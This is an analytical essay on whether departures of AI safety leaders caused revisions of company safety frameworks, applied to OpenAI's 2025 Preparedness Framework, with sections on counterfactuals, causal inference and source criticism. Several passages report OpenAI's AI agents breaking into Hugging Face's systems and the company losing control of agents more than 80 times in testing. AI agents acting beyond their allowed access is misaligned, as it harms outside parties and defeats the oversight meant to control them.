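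No investigation of an AI company comes close to 1%. Former employees who disliked a policy may be much more willing to talk to a reporter than the executives who approved it. If that makes evidence of removed opposition twice as easy to find, nine of twelve gives a uniform-weights factor of only about 2.9. Relying on the company's own announcements creates the opposite bias, because they are more likely to mention competition or new research than a colleague who was in the way. Collecting more observations from either kind of source doesn't make it reliable. A leader's silence also has to be interpreted in light of what that leader was free to say.

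## What would have happened if the person had stayed?

Saying that a departure caused a revision implies a claim about what the company would have done had the leader stayed. A claim about what would have happened in other circumstances is called a *counterfactual*. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactuals in 1973. In its simplest form, event C caused event E if both happened and E would not have happened without C.

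Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers who can't run experiments have only two ways to test a causal claim. They can imagine the case without the supposed cause, or find real cases that resemble it but lack the cause. He bases this on a statistical rule about a study's degrees of freedom, which equal the number of cases minus the number of possible causes under study, minus one. A study of one company and one departure has 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 degrees of freedom, so it supports no valid conclusion until the investigator adds real or imagined cases.

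Nobody can observe an imagined case in which the person stayed, and a real comparison case may differ from the original in some way the investigator has missed. Fearon argues that comparing real cases also relies on counterfactuals. Someone who compares OpenAI with a company that kept its safety leader assumes that OpenAI would have behaved like that company if its own leader had stayed.

Many historians distrust counterfactuals, and E. H. Carr dismissed them as a parlour game. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, takes the complaint seriously because people tend to build "counterfactuals of convenience" that support what they already believe. A critic of an AI company can imagine that the departed leader would have resisted the policy change, while the company can imagine that its executives would have made the change anyway.

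### Which counterfactuals are usable

Levy proposes rules that make it harder to invent whichever story suits. He builds on earlier work, including criteria that Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out in 1996. One of his examples is the claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had been president. It resembles the question about safety leaders, since both put a different person in an office and ask whether the institution would have acted differently. On Levy's account, a good counterfactual has these features:

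- The change to history is clear, small and easy to imagine. Tetlock and Belkin call this a "minimal rewrite". A few hundred more votes in Florida would have made Gore president.
- The investigator's other assumptions about the imagined world are consistent with one another.
- The prediction covers a fairly short period and relies on generalisations that have evidence behind them.
- People in the imagined world react to the change, and their reactions may return events to their original course. Gore would have faced the same public fear after the attacks of September 2001.
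- The investigator tests the counterfactual against competing ones.

Tetlock and Belkin also want a counterfactual to have consequences that can be checked. This is possible because the generalisation behind it should also hold in actual cases. If a safety leader's objections would have stopped a change in June, they should have stopped similar changes while the leader was in post. If executives overruled the leader on two model releases that spring, they would probably have overruled the leader on the framework too.

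### What has to change for the leader to stay?

The answer depends on why the leader left. If the leader took a job elsewhere, the investigator can imagine that the offer never came. This is a good counterfactual because nothing else at the company changes.

A reorganisation is harder to remove from the imagined history. If executives broke up the leader's team while restructuring the company, imagining no restructuring would keep the leader in post, but it would also remove the restructuring's other effects on the framework. The comparison would then show the effect of the whole restructuring, not just the departure. It is better to imagine that the executives restructured the company but kept this team.

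This question is hardest to answer for protest resignations. The easiest way to imagine the leader staying is to suppose that executives dropped the planned revision to the safety framework. The old framework then survives, but only because the investigator has assumed that it does. This counterfactual shows that the plan caused the departure, but the claim under test is that the departure caused the revision.

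Lewis's own approach avoids the problem. He would keep history the same until just before the event and then change one small thing, so that the leader writes the resignation letter but never sends it. The plan is still pending, and the investigator has to ask whether the executives would have listened to someone whose objections they had already rejected. If they had already made their decision, they would not have listened, and the departure made no difference.

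The leader might also have stayed because executives offered a concession, such as leaving one clause alone. This scenario is plausible, but comparing it with what happened would mostly show the effect of the concession, not of the departure. The leader could have won the same clause by threatening to resign and then left a month later for another reason.

"The leader stays" has to mean that the leader keeps the post and its responsibilities, since several of OpenAI's departures were moves to other jobs in the company. The counterfactual then has no successor, so it must also leave out whatever the successor did to the framework. Comparing it with what happened therefore mixes the effect of losing the old leader's objections with the effect of the successor's ideas. An investigator can separate the two with a second counterfactual, in which the leader leaves but the company appoints a successor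 with the same views. If that successor would also have held up the change, the change depended on whom the company appointed.

Executives who meet resistance to a change can wait, split the proposal into smaller parts, ask another team to write it, or reassign the person who objects. A leader who stayed another six months might only have delayed the revision by that long, so anyone who claims the old commitment would have survived should specify for how long.

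### Who can change a safety framework?

Whether a leader who stayed could have stopped a revision depends partly on formal authority, which the companies' published rules describe.

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the Preparedness team or any other team that wanted a change had to submit the new wording with the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of safety leaders, assessed the proposal. Its chair then sent the proposal to the chief executive or a designee for a final decision, with a copy to the board of directors, which could reverse that decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps most of this procedure but doesn't specify who drafts changes.

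| Document | Who proposes changes | Who advises or oversees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | Preparedness or any other team | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee. The board can reverse the decision. |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Not specified, though the Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee. The board can reverse the decision. |
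| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | Safety Advisory Group, heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, and four others | Legal department runs the process. Two boards or board committees oversee material updates. | Not specified |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board of directors |

Both versions of OpenAI's framework rule out a "filibuster" by the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership can decide without the group, and it appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so leadership could replace a stubborn majority within a year. A head of Preparedness could therefore draft revisions, argue against them, and try to get the board's attention, but could not block them.

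Anthropic's rule for changing its safety policy comes closer to giving a member of staff a veto. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. If both people must agree to a proposal, an officer who refused could keep a change from reaching the board, at least until the company found another officer. The rule gives no part in the process to anyone else who leads safety work at Anthropic.

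OpenAI has no equivalent of the signature requirement imagined earlier, under which no framework takes effect until the head of safety signs it. Anyone who thinks a departure there removed the obstacle to a revision has to show that the leader had informal power. The leader may well have had it, since executives may give way to avoid an embarrassing resignation or a complaint to the board, and whoever writes the draft decides which options the others see. A formal veto can also have little effect if executives can replace the person who holds it. The outcomes of earlier disputes are therefore better evidence of a leader's power than the formal rules are.

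The rules do suggest what documents should exist. If OpenAI followed its 2023 procedure when it prepared the 2025 framework, someone wrote a justification for each change, and the board and employees could see the decision, perhaps with parts redacted. Those documents would show who proposed what.

### When the revision was coming anyway

Suppose a leader has been holding up a revision to the company's safety framework. The leader leaves in March, and the company adopts the revision in April. In May a competitor releases a much stronger model, which would have led the executives to overrule the leader in June. The framework would have changed by December even if the leader had stayed. By the simple counterfactual test, then, the departure did not cause the company to revise its framework that year, although it did allow the company to adopt the revision in April.

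Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, where one cause produces an outcome before a backup can. In their usual example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and smashes it, but Billy's would have smashed it if she hadn't thrown. The simple test gives the absurd result that Suzy's throw did not break the bottle.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl changed the test to handle such cases, letting the investigator hold some facts as they actually were while removing the suspected cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. At the company, the executives never overruled the leader in June, because by then there was nothing left to overrule. If that stays fixed and the leader doesn't leave, no revision happens, so the departure was a cause.

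In *overdetermination*, two sufficient causes operate at the same time. Suppose the leader leaves the day before the approval meeting, and the executives, worried about a competitor, have already resolved to ignore all objections. Either fact would have been enough. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version of the theory also lets the investigator suppose that the executives had made no such resolution, and it counts both facts as causes. Halpern's 2015 version lets the investigator hold fixed only facts that were actually true. Under that version, the two facts together are a cause, and each alone is only part of it.

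These definitions help assign credit or blame, but most people who ask about a departure want to know whether the commitment would have lasted if the leader had stayed. In both examples it would not have lasted the year, whichever definition is used. In the pre-emption example, the departure did affect the date, since there would have been no revision in April without it. It might also have affected the wording, because a leader who stayed could have gotten a sentence changed even if the executives overruled them in June.

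Anthropic gave three reasons for its 2026 rewrite: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was against regulation, and a single company would find the strictest requirements very hard to meet. None of these depends on who held which post. If they were the real reasons, they were a strong backup cause, and some kind of rewrite was probably coming even without a departure.

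They don't settle what the new text had to contain, though. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before deploying models above some level of capability. A leader who stayed might have won one of those commitments.

A company can also respond to competitive pressure without rewriting its framework. GovAI points out that Anthropic's previous policy had a footnote allowing the company to lower its safeguards if competitors were not taking equivalent measures. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. A company whose safety leader stayed might have kept its framework,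 used such a clause, and behaved much as it did under the revised framework.

Several pressures can push a company to revise its safety framework at once, even if nobody leaves. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its rewrite after finding that Astra, its next model, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and after another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its tighter safety measures were not solely a response to the break-in. OpenAI had also written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached the "Critical" threshold. Some revision was therefore due in 2026 whoever was in charge of safety.

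Investigators should still be wary of concluding that a revision was inevitable. Levy gives the end of the Cold War as an example of hindsight bias, since many people now see it as overdetermined though it had once seemed highly improbable. He notes that considering alternative scenarios partly corrects the bias. Written records of what people at the company expected a few months before the revision would also help, if any exist.

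### What could rates tell us?

If enough companies had lost safety leaders, an investigator could estimate how often a departure causes a policy change. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2017) discusses Ann, who took a drug and died. The *probability of causation* is the probability that she would have lived if she had not taken it. Even the best experimental data usually give only a range for this number, because nobody sees the same person both with and without the drug.

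Suppose that companies revise their frameworks within six months 30% of the time after a departure, and 20% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that the two groups of companies are alike in every other way. Out of 100 companies that lost a leader, 30 revised their frameworks. If none of them had lost a leader, about 20 would have done so. At least 10 of the 30 revisions must then be due to departures, so the probability of causation is at least

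(0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30 = 1/3

The probability of causation could be higher than 33%, because some departures may prevent revisions, for example by leaving nobody to write them. In the extreme case, the 20 companies that would have revised without a departure are all among the 70 that did not revise, and departures caused all 30 actual revisions. The probability therefore lies between 33% and 100%, and it is 33% if departures never prevent revisions. The lower bound exceeds 50% only if departures more than double the rate of revision.

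The formula requires that the groups be otherwise alike. Suppose departures have no effect, but companies under heavy competitive pressure revise 40% of the time and other companies 10%. If two-thirds of the companies that lost a leader were under pressure, but only one-third of those that did not, the revision rates are again 30% and 20%. The formula would attribute at least a third of the revisions to departures, even though departures caused none of them.

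Evidence about the steps between a departure and a policy change can narrow the range. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2014) analyses cases where a cause works only through an intermediate step. The approval meeting modelled earlier is an example, because a departure mattered only if it left nobody to object. Suppose nobody objects at 80% of meetings after a departure and at 40% of meetings when the leader stays. Companies adopt the change 35% of the time if nobody objects and 10% of the time if someone does. These figures produce the same overall rates of 30% and 20%.

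Now the investigator learns that nobody objected in a particular case. The chance that the departure caused the silence is at least (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8, or 50%, and the chance that the silence caused the adoption is at least (0.35 − 0.10)/0.35, or 71%. If the two steps are independent, the probability of causation is at least 36%. The upper limit falls to 75%, because if the leader had stayed, someone would have objected at only 60% of the meetings, and 0.6/0.8 is 75%. If the minutes record an objection, the probability of causation is again zero, provided that departures never provoke objections.

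Nobody can calculate such rates for AI companies. GovAI counted 12 with safety frameworks in early 2026. By the usual statistical standards, reliably telling a 30% rate from a 20% rate takes about 290 six-month periods of each kind. Twelve companies could have supplied at most 72 periods since September 2023, and most adopted their frameworks later than that. The periods would also differ from one another. OpenAI, for example, has had very few six-month periods without a departure to use for comparison.

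The counts would also depend on what qualifies as a revision. Anthropic described version 2.1 as a set of minor updates, although that version added a new capability threshold and split an existing one in two. With ten periods in each group, counting or ignoring one such version could create or remove the whole difference between 30% and 20%.

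## Which testimony and records can be relied on?

Without usable rates, a conclusion about any one departure depends mostly on testimony and whatever documents become available. Historians assess such material through *source criticism*, asking who made a statement, how close they were to the decision, how soon afterwards they spoke, whom they were addressing and what they stood to gain.

The last question often changes the weight of a statement most. An executive who wants credit for a policy will say it came from careful research whether or not it did, so the statement has a likelihood ratio near 1. An executive who admits that the company pushed a policy through once its main critic had left gains nothing by saying so, and would hardly ever say it if it were false. American courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but they sometimes allow one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable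 person would have made it only if they believed it.

It can be hard to tell how much a speaker risked by making a statement. In late 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's treatment of outside critics. According to Mint's *OpenAI accused of using intimidation tactics*, he wrote that he was doing so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". That makes the criticism more credible than the same words from a competitor. But he also wrote that he had come to see his role as something like a "public advocate", so speaking out was partly his job.

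### Four kinds of testimony

Jan Leike gave a firsthand account of his resignation from OpenAI on social media in May 2024, within days of leaving. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had lost out to product launches. He also described a long disagreement with the company's leaders that had reached a breaking point.

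Leike's claim that OpenAI had not given his team the computing power it had promised was specific enough to check, and OpenAI would have had the figures. In August 2024 Sam Altman reaffirmed the pledge to devote at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, but this does not show that the company had kept it. However, The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* notes that Leike went on to join Anthropic, a rival. Criticism of OpenAI suited his next employer, so an investigator would want to know whether he was already talking to Anthropic when he wrote it.

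Even if accurate, Leike's statement is mainly evidence of a disagreement over priorities and resources. It doesn't mention a planned change to the Preparedness Framework, and the next version came out 11 months later. It may count slightly against the idea that his exit removed an obstacle to that version, because a leader who couldn't get the computing power promised to his team was probably in a poor position to block a company policy.

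David Robinson was closer to the framework. He had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and had overseen safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. His essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, days after he resigned. His criticism carries some extra weight because it covers his own work, although people who leave also have a reason to distance themselves from what they did.

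Robinson wrote the essay for a general magazine to persuade readers that AI companies should draw on safety expertise from other fields, and that new science should come before anyone builds much more capable systems. Newspapers mostly quoted its passages about culture. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, for example, quotes a description of a safety approach that "starts with unimpeded optimism". Robinson may be right about the culture, but such remarks cannot show when a decision was made or who objected to it.

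Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports him saying that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in thinking, but that the company's pace made this next to impossible. This suggests that staying would have changed little. His testimony is useful because he knew the company, but it also justifies his decision to leave.

News reports of the essay differ on Robinson's position. Tom's Hardware calls him a Safety Transparency Lead, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) calls him head of OpenAI's safety department. Kommersant's description is closer to the job of Johannes Heidecke, who had left in July. The error matters because a department head would more easily pass the test of having a say over the change. All these articles derive from one essay, so they count as one piece of evidence. Matias (2026), who knows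 Robinson, praised his wisdom and principles when sharing the essay. This is evidence of his honesty but not of what happened inside the company.

The third kind of testimony is a company's stated reasons. OpenAI (2026), for example, presented its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules. Outsiders can check this against the laws, which makes it more useful than a claim to have learned from experience. But no company minds citing legal compliance as a reason. If a company would cite new legislation 70% of the time when that was its main reason and 50% of the time when it wasn't, the statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

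Companies give different accounts to different audiences too. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. An admission to an investigator is stronger evidence than a press release because it runs against the company's interest. But the public knows about this admission only through the state's lawsuit, and the state chose which admissions to include.

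OpenAI also admitted, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers thought important. This may be the more interesting admission for process tracing, because it implies that someone inside the company held a view it did not follow. An analyst would still need evidence of whether and when those researchers objected.

Employees sometimes publish accounts of a company's decisions, as Holden Karnofsky did for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. They may know far more than press staff, but their employer still has an interest in how the decision is described.

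Anonymous accounts are the hardest to judge because the reader can't check what the speaker gained or how much they saw. The remark mentioned earlier about how much power Aleksander Mądry once had at OpenAI has this problem, as does the disputed report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. The reporter may know that the source was in the room, but the reader has to rely on the reporter's judgement.

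Some anonymous accounts are easier to check. In July 2024 Reuters reported on a letter, provided by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in which unnamed whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's secrecy agreements. According to Finansavisen's *Varsku fra AI-ansatte* (2024), a Norwegian summary of the Reuters report, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation. Their anonymity matters less here because the SEC could check the allegation against the agreements.

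### What former staff were free to say

Some former OpenAI staff had a financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's use of *non-disparagement agreements*, which are promises not to criticise someone, in this case a former employer, became public in May 2024. Clauses backing these agreements let the company revoke stock options it had already granted, so an employee who criticised it could have lost pay they had already earned. Leike's posts appeared that same month. If those terms applied to him, he risked a great deal by speaking, and his criticism deserves more weight.

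The Decoder reports that OpenAI removed both the silence requirement and the stock clauses in May 2024, citing a post by Altman that August. The Hindu's article on the same post says that the company *would* remove the non-disparagement clause. The Decoder's version is probably right, since it gives a month. The difference affects how to interpret a former employee's silence that June. Investigators should ask each former employee which terms they signed and whether the company has released them from those terms.

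Although these agreements have ended, confidentiality rules still cover internal information, which includes most of what process tracing needs. A former safety leader may now be free to call a policy reckless, but not to publish a draft of it or name the meeting where they argued against it. This probably helps explain why public statements by former staff are so general.

Some staff may see even permitted disclosures as risky. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Kommersant, the company accused them of passing confidential information to an organisation that works on AI safety. California has alleged that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, but OpenAI has not conceded this.

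An internal message written before someone leaves can avoid some of these problems. According to Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*, Rosie Campbell announced her resignation on OpenAI's internal Slack and published the message days later. Her colleagues could have spotted a false claim about the company. But she may have planned to publish the message when she wrote it, so an investigator should not treat it as private.

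### When does silence count as evidence?

Missing evidence counts against an explanation only to the extent that an investigator would likely have found it if it existed. Bennett and Checkel use the example of feeling in a pocket for change. A coin would be hard to miss, so feeling none is strong evidence that the pocket is empty. Failing to find the minutes of a confidential meeting online is much weaker evidence that they don't exist.

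A formula makes the difference clear. Let *p* be the chance that the evidence exists if the explanation is true, *q* the chance that it exists if the explanation is false, and *d* the chance that the investigator would find it if it existed. Then the chance of finding nothing is 1 − *dp* if the explanation is true and 1 − *dq* if it is false, so the likelihood ratio of finding nothing is

(1 − *dp*) / (1 − *dq*)

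When *d* is close to zero the ratio is close to 1, and the silence tells the investigator almost nothing.

Suppose the explanation requires that a safety leader objected to a change. There is a 90% chance that a written objection exists if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. With even prior odds and invented values of *d*, finding no objection has these effects:

| Search | Chance of finding an objection that exists | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Resulting probability |
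|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources, for confidential minutes | 2% | 0.98 | −0.1 dB | 50% |
| Emails that a court has ordered the company to hand over | 50% | 0.58 | −2.4 dB | 37% |
| Every version of the draft, with comments | 95% | 0.16 | −8.0 dB | 14% |

Most outside investigations are in the first row. An investigator who finds nothing there should not drop the explanation or become more confident in it. Bennett and Checkel say that unavailable evidence lowers the highest probability an investigator can assign to an explanation. In this example, finding the objection would have raised the probability to 90%, but without access to the minutes it stays at 50%.

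The same formula applies to people. Suppose a leader who had opposed a revision would say so publicly half the time if free to speak, but only 5% of the time under a non-disparagement agreement. Suppose also that a leader who had not opposed it would never claim otherwise. Starting from even odds, silence lowers the probability of opposition to 33% if the leader was free to speak, but only to 49% if the leader was bound by the agreement. William Saunders, a member of Leike's team who resigned in February 2024, answered "no comment" when asked why. That may show only that he thought he could not answer, though many people drew conclusions from it.

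Even when the search was good, the conclusion to draw from a missing record also depends on the prior odds. After Altman's dismissal in November 2023, 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return. Gizmodo reported in May 2024 that Leike's name was missing from the most complete public copy it could find, which had 702 signatures. Because the copy had 95% of the signatures, a missing name is about 20 times as likely for someone who never signed as for someone who did. But 68 employees were missing from the copy and 36 of them must have signed later, so someone picked at random from the 68 would have only a 47% chance of never having signed. Leike's later quarrel with the company's leaders raises the figure for him, though by how much is a matter of judgement. Someone might also have signed late because they were travelling.

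The formula assumes that *d* doesn't depend on what the evidence contains. That assumption fails when the company holds the minutes and chooses whether to release them. Suppose the minutes exist, and there is a 90% chance that they record an objection if the leader opposed the change and a 10% chance if not. Suppose also that the company has a 60% chance of releasing minutes without an objection and a 5% chance of releasing minutes with one. The chance that it releases nothing is then 89.5% if the leader opposed the change and 45.5% if not, so if it releases nothing, the odds that the leader opposed the change roughly double.

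Missing minutes are useful evidence only if the company often publishes such minutes. If it releases 1% of harmless minutes and 0.1% of embarrassing ones, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.007, so their absence is almost no evidence that they are embarrassing. AI companies hardly ever publish minutes of meetings about their safety frameworks, so it would be a mistake to treat unpublished minutes as a sign of a cover-up.

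### Ways to get internal records

Several laws, lawsuits and agreements could bring out a company's records even if it doesn't choose to release them. The most useful would be dated drafts and written objections.

| Route | Could it date a draft? | Could it show an objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications under California's SB 53 | Only the finished text | No |
| Change logs under the EU Code of Practice | Only the finished text | Probably not |
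| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Yes, if safety policy came up | Yes, if safety policy came up |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Congressional and Federal Trade Commission inquiries | Yes, if anyone publishes the documents | Yes, if anyone publishes the documents |
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | Possibly, through board papers | Possibly, through board papers |
| Outside assessors | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

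California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change to their frameworks. This limits how long a company can keep an adopted change private, but at 5.8 departures a year there is still a 38% chance that at least one safety leader leaves in any 30-day period. The justification deserves as much scepticism as any other stated reason.

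OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If it can change that document without materially changing the *Frontier Governance Framework*, SB 53 might not require it to justify the change.

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to record each update to their safety framework in a change log, with the date, what changed and why. The log is more useful than a blog post if it explains each clause separately, but it describes the finished version. A company has no reason to mention in it that a former head of safety had argued against a clause.

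Lawsuits can produce better evidence because a court can order each side to hand over emails and have witnesses questioned under oath. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its original non-profit purpose. The exhibits and depositions are most likely to help with the company's early years, its governance and the board's dismissal of Altman. They could date a draft of the Preparedness Framework only if one side thought the draft was relevant to the dispute. An email is usually a better guide to a date than a deposition taken years later, since even an honest witness may misremember whether a meeting came before or after a colleague left.

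Lawsuits can also discourage people from talking. Critics accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to demand documents from small non-profits. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, said he received a demand that in practice covered every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. A former safety leader who knows this may be reluctant to speak even in confidence.

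California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 is more promising. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. A safety framework is a set of such promises, so its drafts and any staff warnings about it could be relevant evidence. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

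Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. The office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, and it has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That appeal could produce new witnesses, but the search bias discussed earlier would apply.

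Congressional committees and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can also force companies to hand over documents. The commission usually keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so outsiders may learn nothing from its inquiries for years. Members of Congress publish more readily, as Grassley's office did with the whistleblowers' letter, but they choose what to publish and often have a political purpose.

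The attorneys general of California and Delaware gained another source of influence over OpenAI when they allowed it to restructure in 2025. They obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. To check compliance, the attorneys general would presumably need to see what the board considered, which could include papers on a revised framework. The agreements came after the April 2025 framework, so they are more likely to help with the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

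The newest route is the outside assessment that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026. It signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its researchers. These records would help show how a model behaved and whether OpenAI's safeguards caught it, but someone investigating a departure needs records of who argued for which policy.

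Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that none of the four assessments will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR will study one large training run. Transluce will review alignment tests for six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It hopes to return in early 2027 to look at, among other things, how test results inform release decisions. None of the assessments comes closer to the framework than that. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

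Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

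*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) also reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can see OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Even so, a researcher is unlikely to tell an assessor about a blocked clause if OpenAI will learn of the conversation first.

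Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) judges these terms harshly, and the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But the article's facts come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, so readers can check them. Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, says that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He has an obvious grievance, but his account is first-hand and fits the terms that the assessors later published.

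One provision of Apollo's agreement would be useful in any investigation of a company. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If the report left the subject out, readers would not know that Apollo had looked for the evidence and that OpenAI had declined to confirm it.

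## Did the change of preparedness head shape OpenAI's April 2025 framework?

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, about three weeks after the head of its Preparedness team had moved to another job. No drafts or minutes are public, so any test of whether the move shaped the framework has to rely on published documents, press reports and a few remarks by a spokesperson.

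### Two changes of leader

Aleksander Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* puts the decision less than a week before Monday 22 July, when a group of senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety, so OpenAI probably decided between 16 and 19 July.

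CNBC's sources described this as a removal. Altman said Mądry was working on a "very important research project", according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over the team. Verdict quoted Altman as calling this "part of unifying our safety work".

OpenAI did not announce Candela's move. On 14 April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that "three weeks ago", or around 24 March, he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had not written code for work in 11 years and wanted to get back to it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the move the next day.

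An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently restructured its safety organisation, bringing "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", which Sandhini Agarwal had led since about mid-February, and spreading the Preparedness team's work across several teams. OpenAI did not permanently abolish the post of preparedness head. It later hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*.

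### Did OpenAI weaken the framework?

The removed-opposition explanation predicts that the text moved in a direction the departed leader had resisted, so testing it requires knowing which way the text moved. Reviewers disagreed about that. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better but underspecified". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts split. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" and also that he was "overall happy" to see the update.

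| What OpenAI changed | On paper | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped persuasion as a tracked risk | Looser | OpenAI still restricts political uses through other policies |
| Removed the low and medium grades | Neither | OpenAI says the grades played no operational part |
| Allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | Looser | OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
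| Added safeguards against misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, for large-scale internal use | Stricter | Only the cybersecurity category clearly triggers them |
| Stopped promising to test models fine-tuned for misuse | Looser | AI Lab Watch says OpenAI had ignored the promise |
| Replaced promised outside audits with outside evaluation when OpenAI thinks it warranted | Looser | AI Lab Watch says OpenAI had ignored this promise too |
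| Moved nuclear risks and some risks from autonomous models to a list for further research | Looser | OpenAI says it cannot yet measure these risks well enough |

OpenAI's reason for removing the lower grades is doubtful, because the grades had evidently had some use. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report for a web-browsing research tool, cited "medium" ratings in all four risk areas as a reason for strengthening the company's safeguards.

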